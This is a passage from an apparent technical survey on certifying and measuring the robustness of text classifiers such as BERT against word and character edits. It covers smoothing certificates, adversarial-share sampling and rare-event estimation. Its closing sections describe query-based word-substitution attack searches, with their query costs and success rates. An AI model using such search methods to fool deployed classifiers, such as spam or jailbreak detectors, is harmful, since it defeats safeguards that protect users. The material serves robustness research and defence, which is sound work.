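Interval methods assume that the text keeps its length. Inserting one character shifts everything after it, and the boxes no longer line up with the positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid boxes altogether in their method LipsLev, which applies to convolutional networks that read text character by character. It calculates a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that one insertion, deletion or replacement of a character can change the margin by at most G. Since k edits can then change it by at most kG, the label is safe up to a Levenshtein distance of at least

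⌊margin / G⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can flip the label. With several rival classes, the smallest of the results counts.

To find G, LipsLev multiplies together the largest effect each part of the network can have. An inserted or deleted character can contribute no more than the length of the longest character vector, and a replacement no more than the largest distance between two character vectors. The convolutional layers and the final layer can each multiply a difference by at most a factor that depends on their weights. If the largest effects are 2, 3 and 0.5, then G is 3.

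The intermediate results are sequences of vectors that can differ in the number of vectors they contain, so ordinary Levenshtein distance does not apply to them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a distance that aligns two sequences, then sums the distances between paired vectors and the norms of unpaired ones. Once G is known, certifying a text takes one run of the classifier and a division.

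The team compared LipsLev with brute force, which finds the true figure by testing every text one edit away, and with a version of interval bound propagation adapted to insertions and deletions. The table shows the percentage of all test texts that the classifier labelled correctly and that each method could certify. The figures for each collection are from the model on which LipsLev did best at one edit.

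| Texts | Correct without edits | Brute force, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Short film reviews | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

On the news topics, LipsLev failed to certify 36.0% of the texts although the classifier labelled them correctly. Brute force found an adversarial example one edit away for only 12.7% of the texts, so the other 23.3% are safe from any single edit. Nearly two-thirds of the failed proofs were therefore for safe texts, and counting these as vulnerable would make the classifier look far weaker than it is.

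LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per news text, while brute force took 29 seconds and the interval method took 32. The interval method was slow because it had to pass every text one edit away from the original through the first part of the network. A single news text had up to 85,686 of these, compared with at most 722 when Huang and colleagues allowed only errors involving nearby keys.

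Making networks certifiable in this way greatly reduces their accuracy. On short film reviews, ordinary training produced networks with 86% to 89% accuracy, but their values of G ranged from 129 to 2,850 and LipsLev could certify nothing. Forcing G down to 1 reduced accuracy to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. Penalising large values of G more heavily during training produced nearly constant classifiers, with up to 55.7% of the texts certified. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so certified accuracy means little without the accuracy on unaltered texts.

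LipsLev does not extend to unmodified transformers. Their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit, and most of them group characters into tokens, so one typing error can change several tokens.

### Voting over altered copies

In randomized smoothing, the operator makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on each and returns the class with the most votes. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and requires no analysis of the network. Changing a few words of the text can affect only some of the copies, which limits how far the vote can move.

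The calculation is simplest when the alteration is masking. Each copy keeps s of the text's n words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. *CluCERT* gives a version of the following argument, which comes from a method that Levine and Feizi published for images in 2020.

1. Let p(S) be the probability that the base classifier assigns the class "favourable" to a randomly masked copy of the text S.
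2. Let S′ be a text that differs from S in d words. Mask both texts at the same positions. If all d changed words are hidden, the two copies are identical and must get the same label.
3. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the visible words, and C(n − d, s) of them avoid the changed ones. The copies can therefore receive different labels with a probability of at most Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).
4. It follows that p(S′) ≥ p(S) − Δ. With two classes, the smoothed classifier still answers "favourable" if p(S) − Δ > 1/2.

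If each masked copy of a 20-word review shows two words, there are 190 possible visible pairs. When three words are changed, 136 of those pairs contain only unchanged words. The changes therefore stay hidden with probability 136/190, or 71.6%, and Δ is the remaining 28.4%. If the classifier labels more than 78.4% of the masked copies "favourable", no three changes can overturn the majority. With more than two classes, the top class's lead over the runner-up has to exceed 2Δ, because every affected label might switch from one to the other.

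The next table gives the share of the vote required in the two-class case.

| Words changed | 1 of 20 visible | 2 of 20 visible | 5 of 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 78.4% | impossible |
| 4 | 70.0% | 86.8% | impossible |
| 5 | 75.0% | 94.7% | impossible |
| 6 | 80.0% | impossible | impossible |

Hiding more words makes larger certificates possible but leaves the base classifier fewer words to work with. With five visible words, even a unanimous vote cannot certify three changes. The calculation does not use the lists of substitutes, so the certificate covers replacement by any word, including words that change the meaning.

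In this example, the operator could try all 190 pairs for an exact result. A 200-word text with 20 visible words allows more than 10^27 choices, so in practice the operator draws a random sample and calculates a lower confidence limit for the share of copies classified as "favourable". If 820 out of 1,000 copies are classified this way, the true share is at least about 80% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify three changes in the 20-word review. If 82 out of 100 are, the observed share is the same but the limit is only about 74%, which is too low to certify three changes.

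### Other changes and other kinds of noise

Masking does not use the fact that an attacker may be limited to a list of synonyms. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies texts against an attacker who may replace every word at once, as long as each replacement is on the list. It makes copies of a text by replacing each word with a random draw from that word's pool of up to 100 similar words.

If the attacker changes "slow" to "sluggish", the draws come from the pool for "sluggish". When the two pools share 97 of their 100 words, the draws can be matched so that they agree 97% of the time. If all eight words of the short review change and each pair of pools overlaps this much, the copies are identical with probability 0.97^8, or 78%, so the vote can shift by at most 22 percentage points. With an overlap of 90 words, the probability drops to 43% and no certificate is possible.

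The method depends on synonyms having very similar pools. Ye and colleagues build the pools by following chains of synonyms. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, they all share one pool, so swapping them has no effect on the vote. A more extreme approach would give every word in a chain the same vector, and then no substitution could change the prediction. Jia and colleagues considered this for a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", would merge into one group.

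Pool size involves the same conflict in milder form. For a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues report that enlarging the pools from 20 to 100 words raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2%, while accuracy slipped only from 88.5% to 88.1%. With pools of 1,000 words, accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

Zhao and colleagues combine smoothing with interval bounds. A shallow network first turns the text into a vector, and interval bounds limit how far any permitted rewording can move that vector. The method then adds random Gaussian noise to the vector many times and takes a vote. For noise of standard deviation σ, the vote is safe against any movement up to

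R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 1.28. If the interval bounds show that no rewording moves the vector by more than 1, the text is safe. Only the shallow part needs interval bounds, so the rest of the network can be deep. The method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions.

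Deleting words instead of masking them extends the guarantee to changes of length. In the method of Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, each word disappears from a copy with probability p, independently of the others. If an attacker has replaced r words, all of them disappear with probability p^r, and the copy could then equally well have come from the original text. This makes Δ equal to 1 − p^r, and the certified radius is

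r = ⌊log_p(1 − lead/2)⌋,

where the lead is the difference between the top two vote shares. The formula also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. An insertion or a deletion leaves a surplus word in only one of the two texts, whereas a replacement leaves one in both, so replacements are the worst case.

With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 4. A unanimous vote gives 6, the maximum at this rate, because if seven words are changed, the chance that all of them are deleted is below one half. The median certified radius at this rate was also 6 for collections of spam and unreliable news, so at least half of these texts reached the maximum. The median does not show how much further their robustness extends.

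Raising the rate to 99% increased the median radius for spam to 25 words but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 84.2%. For news items averaging 38 words, the same rate usually left no words, and accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four classes.

Text-CRS covers four kinds of change: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues use a different kind of noise for each. The synonym noise, for example, is more likely to pick words that are closer in meaning, and the deletion noise sets random word vectors to zero. The certificates for insertions and deletions limit how far the word vectors change and how many places the words move in total, rather than directly limiting the number of edits.

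Huang and colleagues (2024) show that this makes the certificates useless for edit distance in any text longer than two words. For example, deleting the first word of a 20-word text moves the other 19 words one place each and moves the emptied slot 19 places to the end. The total movement is 38 places, but the method can certify at most 20.

| Method | Changes covered | Certified size | Accuracy |
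|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of words, each replaced by a listed synonym | All such neighbours | 87.4% certified with BERT on IMDB, at most 3.7 points lost |
| Text-CRS | Synonyms, reordering, insertion or deletion | Separate limits for each kind | 81.7% certified on average |
| CERT-ED | Any insertions, deletions and replacements of words | Median of 2 to 8 edits | 0.2 to 5.2 points lost |
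| *CluCERT* | Replacement by any word | Average of 1.2 to 3.5 words | 84.3% on news and 91.0% on short reviews, without attack |

The certified sizes can't be ranked against each other because the methods permit different changes. SAFER allows every word to change, but only to a listed synonym, whereas two edits under CERT-ED may insert "not" or replace "good" with "bad". Film reviews had the smallest radius and the greatest loss of accuracy in the CERT-ED experiments, possibly because their sentiment can depend on a single word, while spam usually contains many recognisable signs.

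*CluCERT*, from December 2025, applies smoothing to large language models. It fills the masked positions in each copy of the text with similar words, so that the model receives a complete sentence, and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group. With ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, the average radius was 3.51 words on news, 1.58 on short film reviews and 1.16 on maths word problems.

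These radii are larger than a strict proof would support. The masking argument allows for the possibility that every copy showing a changed word switches class. *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by γ, which is meant to be the chance of such a switch, and sets γ to the winning class's share of the vote. This assumes that a copy's label is independent of whether it shows a changed word.

The 20-word review shows how this can go wrong. Of its 190 masked copies, 54 show at least one of the three changed words. Suppose these words express the praise, so the classifier labels all 54 copies "favourable", along with 88 of the other 136. The favourable vote is then 74.7%, and with γ = 0.747 the calculated lower limit after three changes is 53.5%, which appears to certify the text. But if the attacker's three replacements change the label of all 54 copies, the favourable vote falls to 46.3% and the review's label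 flips. The strict bound, with γ = 1, correctly does not certify the text.

*CluCERT* has two further gaps. First, the masking argument requires the filler words to depend only on the visible words, but *CluCERT* chooses synonyms of the hidden ones. Second, the radius applies to a shortened text, from which a language model has removed the less important words. An attacker edits the full text, and that edit could change which words the model keeps.

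### What a smoothing certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the base classifier's answer on the complete text. In the masking example, the base classifier is given only two words at a time. It could mislabel the full review and all its neighbours without changing any vote, and the certificate would still be valid. Certifying a language model by smoothing therefore gives no guarantee to users who query the model directly.

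The operator therefore has to run the vote for every text. Huang and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius, which took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per text on average. In their attack experiments, they used only 100 copies per query to save time. An attacker's submission to a smoothed classifier still counts as one query, even though the operator runs the base classifier 100 or 1,000 times to answer it.

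The guarantee is also statistical. At 95% confidence, sampling error may invalidate up to 5% of certificates on average. More copies allow a stricter confidence level, but they cannot remove the limits of the method itself. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone, because some other base classifier with the same shares would fail just beyond it. A text without a smoothing certificate may therefore still be safe for the classifier in use. LipsLev likewise failed to certify many news texts that were safe.

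An attacker's queries within the certified radius are wasted. For unreliable news articles averaging 270 words, the median CERT-ED certificate at the 90% deletion rate covers about 10^38 texts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a text of this length has nearly two million times as many neighbours with seven replacements as with six, and the certificate gives no information about how many of the seven-replacement neighbours the classifier mislabels.

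## The share of neighbours that are misclassified

A third measure, the adversarial share, covers the errors beyond the safe region. It is the fraction of neighbours within a given distance that the classifier mislabels. For a text S and a limit of r changes,

share_r(S) = misclassified texts in Ω_r(S) / all texts in Ω_r(S).

Yang and colleagues instead use the fraction of neighbours that the classifier labels correctly, which they call PR. The misclassified share is 0 for every r up to the radius and positive beyond it.

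Two texts with the same radius can have very different shares of misclassified neighbours. Suppose a film review and a restaurant review each have eight changeable words, with five substitutes for each word. The classifier mislabels only one of the film review's neighbours, which reads "The plot is slow, but the acting feels truthful and the ending functions gorgeously." The restaurant review reads "The soup was cold, but the waiter seemed kind and the dessert tasted wonderful." Here the classifier mislabels every neighbour in which "kind" becomes "gentle", "tasted" becomes "proved" and "wonderful" becomes "marvellous", whatever happens to the other five words. Both reviews have a radius of 2 because their nearest errors are three changes away.

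| Changes allowed | Neighbours | Errors, film review | Errors, restaurant review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 7,740 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 4 | 51,490 | 1 | 26 |
| Up to 8 | 1,679,615 | 1 | 7,776 |

The share of misclassified neighbours is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes were allowed. As the limit rises from three changes to eight, the restaurant review's share grows from 0.013% to 0.46%, while the film review's share falls to less than one in a million.

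### Estimating the share by sampling

Computing the share exactly means counting all the errors, the hardest of the four problems that Yang and colleagues distinguish. Estimating it is much easier. They draw N texts from Ω_r(S), with every text equally likely, and take the fraction that the classifier mislabels. Each draw is an independent yes-or-no result, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this fraction is likely to be from the true share:

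P(|estimate − share| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.025 with 99.5% confidence, ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, so N is ln(400)/0.00125, or about 4,800. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 draws per text.

The formula does not depend on the size of the perturbation space, so the same 5,000 draws are enough for the film review's 1.7 million neighbours and for a long review with 10^167. However, halving ε quadruples the number of draws, N. The confidence level applies to each text separately, so among 1,000 texts up to five estimates, on average, may be off by more than 0.025.

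### High attack success, low adversarial share

Yang and colleagues applied this estimate to 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per task, allowing changes to up to a quarter of the words, as in their attack. On IMDB reviews, the attack had succeeded against BERT for 89.9% of the texts, yet BERT labelled more than nine in ten random neighbours correctly for 90.66% of the texts. The two percentages add up to 180.56, so if the two samples of reviews are comparable, at least 80% of reviews must be both vulnerable to the attack and have more than nine in ten random neighbours labelled correctly.

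The random neighbours were probably also much further from the original than the adversarial examples. The limit of a quarter of the words allows 53 changes in a 215-word review. If every word had five substitutes, about 93% of the neighbours within that limit would have exactly 53 changes, because each further change multiplies the number of combinations. Real reviews have fewer changeable words, but most random neighbours still have close to the maximum number of changes. The attack's successful examples averaged fewer than five.

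On short film reviews, 90.97% of texts passed the nine-in-ten threshold with BERT and 79.22% with the LSTM. Yang and colleagues report that BERT also did better on the sentence pairs, even though its radii were smaller on that task and the attack succeeded more often against it (84.5%, compared with 76.4% for the LSTM). The radius and the share can therefore rank real classifiers in opposite orders, as they did with the invented classifiers A and B.

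The threshold is lenient, though, because a text passes even if BERT mislabels almost a tenth of its neighbours. An attacker drawing neighbours at random would then need only about ten queries to find a mislabelled one.

### Random and worst-case changes

Research on images had already found that classifiers withstand much larger random changes than deliberate ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared the length of the shortest change that flips an input's label with the greatest distance at which at most a small fraction of random directions, such as 1%, flip it.

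For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is larger than the shortest distance by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The score is w·x + b, and a step of length t straight towards the boundary changes it by t‖w‖. A step of the same length in a random direction changes it by t‖w‖ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and w. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. Most of a random step therefore runs parallel to the boundary, and the step has to be about √d times as long to cross it.

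In tests on handwritten fours and fives, with every image scaled to length 1, a change of length 0.08 was enough on average to flip the label given by a linear classifier with a 7% test error. Random noise had to exceed length 0.97 to flip the label in more than 1% of directions. The ratio of these lengths is about 12, which is within the theorem's range of roughly 9 to 19 for images of 784 pixels. Classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of 10 to 11.

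*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. It also covers attackers who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The smallest change that causes an error is then about √(d/m) times the smallest in the full space, so an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions can find an error at about ten times the minimum distance.

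These theorems apply to vectors that can move in any direction, whereas word swaps allow only certain changes. But the same thing happens with the word-weight classifier from the previous section. The film review has a margin of 2.3, and replacing all eight of its words with their worst substitutes lowers the margin by 2.8. Suppose the other four substitutes for each word have no effect. A random neighbour contains any particular worst substitute with probability 1/6, so the margin falls by an average of 2.8/6, or 0.47, which is about a fifth of the drop needed to flip the label.

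An error requires a fall of more than 2.3, so the worst substitutes left out must account for less than 0.5. Counting the combinations gives 426 misclassified neighbours out of 1,679,615, or 0.025%. An attacker who knows the weights can construct a misclassified neighbour immediately, while one who chooses substitutes at random would need about 3,900 attempts on average.

The gap between random and chosen swaps widens with the length of the text when random swaps can raise the margin as well as lower it. Suppose each of 53 swaps moves the margin by an amount a, up or down with equal probability. The effects mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √53 × a, or 7.3a. An attacker who chooses every swap to lower the margin lowers it by 53a. BERT does not add up words like this, so the calculation doesn't predict its error rates, but it explains how BERT can classify a text correctly after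 53 random swaps and misclassify it after five chosen ones.

### Adversarial examples as ordinary errors

Yang and colleagues suggest that some adversarial examples are essentially generalization errors, the mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on new data. The idea comes from research on images. An adversarial example that could plausibly occur naturally, or "on the manifold", is just another natural input that the classifier gets wrong. To apply this to text, they assume that writers choose among synonyms roughly at random, which would make every neighbour a text that somebody might write.

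A classifier's ordinary error rate and the large number of possible rewordings can plausibly explain why adversarial examples exist, without a special theory. BERT mislabels 7.7% of ordinary IMDB test reviews, and a single review can have 10^31 rewordings. Even if BERT mislabelled only one in a billion of these, there would be 10^22 misclassified rewordings of that review.

Choosing each substitute independently at random is harder to defend. Writers choose words that fit together, and few would write that an ending "functions gorgeously". Random neighbours with dozens of independent swaps are even less like natural reviews. A low share of misclassified neighbours among them is therefore only indirect evidence of how BERT handles the variation in ordinary writing.

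An adversarial example is also an error only if its original label still fits the altered text. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, asked people to judge the output of three attacks on news and film reviews. Between 69% and 93% of the altered sentences kept their original label, depending on the attack and the kind of text, and the judges rated fluency at 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5. These attacks did not use Yang and colleagues' substitute lists, so the percentages do not carry over directly, but they suggest that the classifier may be right about the altered text in a sizeable minority of supposed errors.

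An attacker can still use the remaining examples, even though it is reasonable to call them ordinary errors. An error on one rewording in a million hardly matters to people who reword texts innocently, but an attacker is looking for that rewording.

### What sampling cannot detect

If none of 5,000 random neighbours is misclassified, the true share may still be above zero. With a share of p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^5000, which is about 5% when p is 0.06%. A sample with no errors therefore rules out only shares above 0.06%, at 95% confidence. An eight-word review could still have up to about 1,000 misclassified neighbours, and a long review with 10^31 rewordings could have up to 6 × 10^27.

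In the invented examples, 5,000 draws would almost certainly find at least one of the restaurant review's 7,776 errors. They would miss all 426 of the word-weight classifier's errors 28% of the time, and the film review's single error 99.7% of the time. A sample of this size cannot reliably distinguish a text with one error from a text with none, so it cannot replace a certificate.

When a probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true value is 10^−10 or 10^−20 (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Measuring a small probability accurately takes even more samples than detecting it. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), estimating a probability of 10^−9 to within 10% takes about 10^11 samples.

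### Estimating very small shares

One remedy is importance sampling, which samples more heavily from texts that are likely to be misclassified and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If p(x) is a text's probability under even sampling and q(x) its probability under the new scheme, each error counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and each correctly classified text still counts as 0. The average over all sampled texts is an unbiased estimate of the share.

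For the word-weight classifier, suppose the sampler draws each word's worst substitute with probability one half and each of the other five options, including the original word, with probability one tenth. Misclassified texts then make up 5.5% of the draws, compared with 0.025% under even sampling. A misclassified text with five worst substitutes and three other options has a weight of about 0.019. Estimating the share with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 4,900 draws with this scheme, compared with about 394,000 with even sampling.

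The scheme works because the weights show which substitutes are likely to cause a misclassification. Wu and Hilton use gradients to get similar information from a neural network. One of their methods adjusts the probability of each token separately. Another takes a random walk through whole texts, favouring those that bring the model closer to the rare output, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

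They tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction when every input token was drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A perturbation space has the same structure, with a list of options at every position. The true probabilities, between 10^−9 and 10^−5, came from more than four billion samples. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model. Both forms of importance sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling.

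However, importance sampling has to find errors before it can count them, so it is at least as hard as an attack. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding any input that causes the rare output. The best of them splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests.

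Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their own method divides a rare event into stages. For a text classifier, this would mean estimating the share of neighbours with a margin below 2, then the share of those with a margin below 1.5, and so on down to zero. If each stage keeps a tenth of the candidates, nine stages reach a probability of 10^−9.

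This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also works with activations, and its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them. The recombination method could still do better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. Such scoring may suit a security assessment, because an estimate that is too low creates false confidence.

Work on larger models has mostly estimated quantities other than the adversarial share. For example, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a rare harmful output when its responses vary at random. The adversarial share concerns random changes to the input of a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Importance sampling could in principle estimate this share, but the results on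 small language models do not show how accurate the estimates would be for BERT or its successors.

### Searching a random part of the space

Adversarial sparsity is measured by letting an attack search only part of the space, which avoids randomly sampling individual errors. Olivier and Raj (2023) developed it for images, not text, in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*. They were dissatisfied with adversarial accuracy, the percentage of inputs on which no attack succeeds. A defence that removed 99% of the errors around every image would still have an adversarial accuracy of zero, the same as no defence.

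In one version of the measure, every colour value in the image moves up or down by a fixed amount. The procedure is:

1. Choose a random combination of ups and downs, and a random order of the colour values.
2. Let a strong attack change the direction of the first m values in that order, keeping the rest fixed.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest m at which the attack succeeds.
4. Repeat with 100 random starting points and average the results.

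A higher average means errors are sparser. The equivalent for the eight-word review would be to start from a random rewording and free one word after another until some combination of the freed words produced an error.

If k errors are scattered at random among the 2^n combinations of n values, the expected sparsity is roughly n − log₂ k, because freeing that many values allows enough combinations to contain one error on average. An undefended network on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs had a sparsity of 56.8, which would mean that about one combination in 10^17 is misclassified. No feasible random sample would find such an error, yet a strong attack misled the network on every image. The conversion from sparsity to share fails if the errors are concentrated in one part of the space, and a weak attack would make them seem rarer than they are.

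Networks trained on adversarial examples had sparsities of 202 to 277. The network with the highest adversarial accuracy (65.8%) had the lowest sparsity, while the network with the highest sparsity had an accuracy of 47.2%. Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over images on which an attack still succeeds. They suggest that better training first protects the images with the fewest errors around them, which removes these images from the average and lowers it.

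The measure can also detect partial protection. Compressing images before classification left adversarial accuracy at zero but raised sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9. The same defence brought no improvement when an attack could instead distribute a fixed total amount of change freely over the image.

### A radius that tolerates some errors

The ordinary radius ends at the first error. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a sampling radius, which measures how far a text can move before errors become common. The method turns a sentence into vectors, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation α, and uses a language model to turn the noisy vectors back into a sentence. The sampling radius is the largest α at which the classifier gives the new sentences the original label with at least a chosen probability, such as 70%.

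A binary search finds the highest noise level at which at least 70% of the generated sentences keep the original sentence's label. At each level, the program generates a batch of sentences and submits them to the classifier, then raises the noise if enough labels match and lowers it if they do not. The search uses only the classifier's labels, not its scores. The result is similar to the random-noise distance in the work on images, but it tolerates errors on 30% of the samples instead of 1%. An adversarial example very close to the original sentence has almost no effect on the result.

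Du and colleagues use the sampling radius to work out what the labels of an undocumented classifier mean. They look for representative sentences with large radii and generate variations on them. Across five classifiers, including detectors of spam and jailbreak prompts, 92.24% of the sentences sampled from the resulting regions received the expected label. The method selects sentences from stable regions, so this figure does not measure the robustness of typical texts. The noise may also change a sentence's meaning, and keeping the same label could then be a mistake.

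### Single-word changes

Xu and colleagues ask how many words in the classifier's whole vocabulary can flip a label. For a word w, κ(w) is the fraction of correctly classified texts that the classifier mislabels when w replaces some word in them. A second measure, ρ, considers every pairing of a text with a vocabulary word and gives the fraction of pairs in which the word cannot flip the label at any position. It follows that

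ρ = 1 − the average of κ over the vocabulary.

Neither measure requires the new word to resemble the old one, so some of the flips are correct responses to a changed meaning.

The team computed both measures exactly for BERT by trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews. On news, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each flip 38.7% or more. On film reviews, 95% of the words could each flip at least 12.4% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each flip 49.4% or more.

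The complement of ρ can overstate the adversarial share, because a pair counts as a failure even if the word flips the label at only one position. News texts average 43 words, so a failure rate of 9.1% among pairs corresponds to an adversarial share of roughly 0.2% to 9.1% among individual one-word changes.

Xu and colleagues then built an attack that inserts one of the 50 words with the highest κ and accepts only sentences similar enough to the original. They also retrained BERT on texts with single-word changes. The table shows ρ on test texts and the attack's success rate before and after retraining, all in per cent.

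| Texts | ρ before | ρ after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 90.1 | 94.1 | 82.7 | 33.7 |
| Film reviews | 77.2 | 83.1 | 93.5 | 61.8 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 76.6 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 71.4 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 64.4 |

Attack success fell whenever ρ rose, but not in proportion. On news, ρ rose by 4 points and attack success fell by 49 points, whereas on hate speech ρ rose by 21 points and attack success fell by only 28. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ρ on film reviews rose from 72.7% to 79.6% while attack success stayed at about 73%. ρ is an average over a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, but the attack needs only one of its 50 chosen words to work at one position.

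## Searching with confidence scores: success against number of queries

An attacker who submits random neighbours of the eight-word review needs about 3,900 queries on average to find one that the word-weight classifier mislabels. Confidence scores greatly shorten the search because the attacker can keep each change that lowers the correct class's score. The simplest of the searches below finds an error in the same classifier within 48 queries.

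### How the number of queries grows

Many attacks, including that of Jin and colleagues, start by ranking the words:

1. Mask or delete each word in turn and record how far the correct class's score falls.
2. Take the words in order, largest fall first. At each one, try all its substitutes and keep the one that lowers the score most.
3. Stop when the label flips or no words are left.

With W words and T substitutes for each, this takes at most W + WT queries, or W + cT if the label flips after c words.

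In each round, a full greedy search tries every substitute at every unchanged position, without ranking the words first. It keeps the single best change and repeats from the changed text. With W words and T substitutes per word, the first round takes WT queries, the second (W − 1)T, and so on, up to a maximum of TW(W + 1)/2 if the search changes every word. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples this maximum. Beam search keeps the b best texts after each round instead of one, so every round after the first takes up to b times as many queries.

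Genetic and particle-swarm searches keep a population of p texts and revise it over g generations. The genetic search replaces one randomly chosen word in each text with the best substitute, and combines words from pairs of texts to produce new texts. The particle-swarm search tries every substitute at every position of every text. It also mixes each text with the best version of it so far and with the best text in the population.

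The table shows these rules applied to the eight-word review, with five substitutes per word. The population searches use 60 texts and 20 generations. Their limits don't include the queries used to set up and mix the population.

| Search | Growth | Limit for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | W × T | 48 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 180 |
| Beam of eight | b × W² × T | 1,160 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 6,000 |
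| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 48,000 |

A search usually stops well before its limit. On the word-weight classifier, full greedy search needs at most 150 queries and finds an error with five changes, the fewest possible. Word ranking needs only 33 queries if it starts with the five words whose substitutes lower the score most. It may rank the words differently, because masking "acting" measures how much the word contributes to the score, not how much a substitute would lower it. In the least favourable order, word ranking changes all eight words and uses all 48 queries.

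In a neural network, the effect of one swap depends on the other words, so a ranking based on the original text may be out of date after the first change. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PARSE* by deleting the least important word and ranking the rest again. Averaged over three classifiers, 72.4% of the words in Yelp reviews and 45.5% of those in short film reviews changed position. These percentages overstate the problem, since one word that drops from fifth place to fiftieth moves 45 others up by one. Most exchanges were between words of similar importance. Full greedy search avoids the problem by testing every remaining position again after each change, but it needs many more queries.

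### Comparing searches on equal terms

A new search often comes with a new list of substitutes, which makes it hard to tell which of the two raised the success rate. Zhan, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, criticise earlier work for not separating the two effects properly. Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by running ten variants of the searches above with the same substitutes and filters.

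They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews, and BERT alone on 1,000 sentence pairs. The substitutes came from an embedding that pushes antonyms apart, from HowNet, or from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. Every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. No search could change a word twice or alter the small grammatical words, and none had a limit on queries. The original genetic and particle-swarm programs could mix texts without checking the result against these filters, so they added that check.

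The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp with WordNet substitutes. It omits a variant that ranks words by gradients, because computing gradients requires the network's parameters. The average number of queries covers successful attacks only. The last column covers only reviews on which every search succeeded, so the figures for all searches come from the same texts.

| Search | Success (%) | Average queries | Words changed (%) |
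|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9 | 118 | 11.2 |
| Ranking by deleted word | 54.3 | 238 | 9.4 |
| Ranking by masked word | 55.3 | 232 | 9.0 |
| Ranking by masked word and best substitute | 58.2 | 395 | 6.1 |
| Full greedy | 63.2 | 1,480 | 4.8 |
| Beam of four | 65.9 | 5,033 | 4.5 |
| Beam of eight | 67.3 | 9,674 | 4.5 |
| Genetic | 62.1 | 8,257 | 6.7 |
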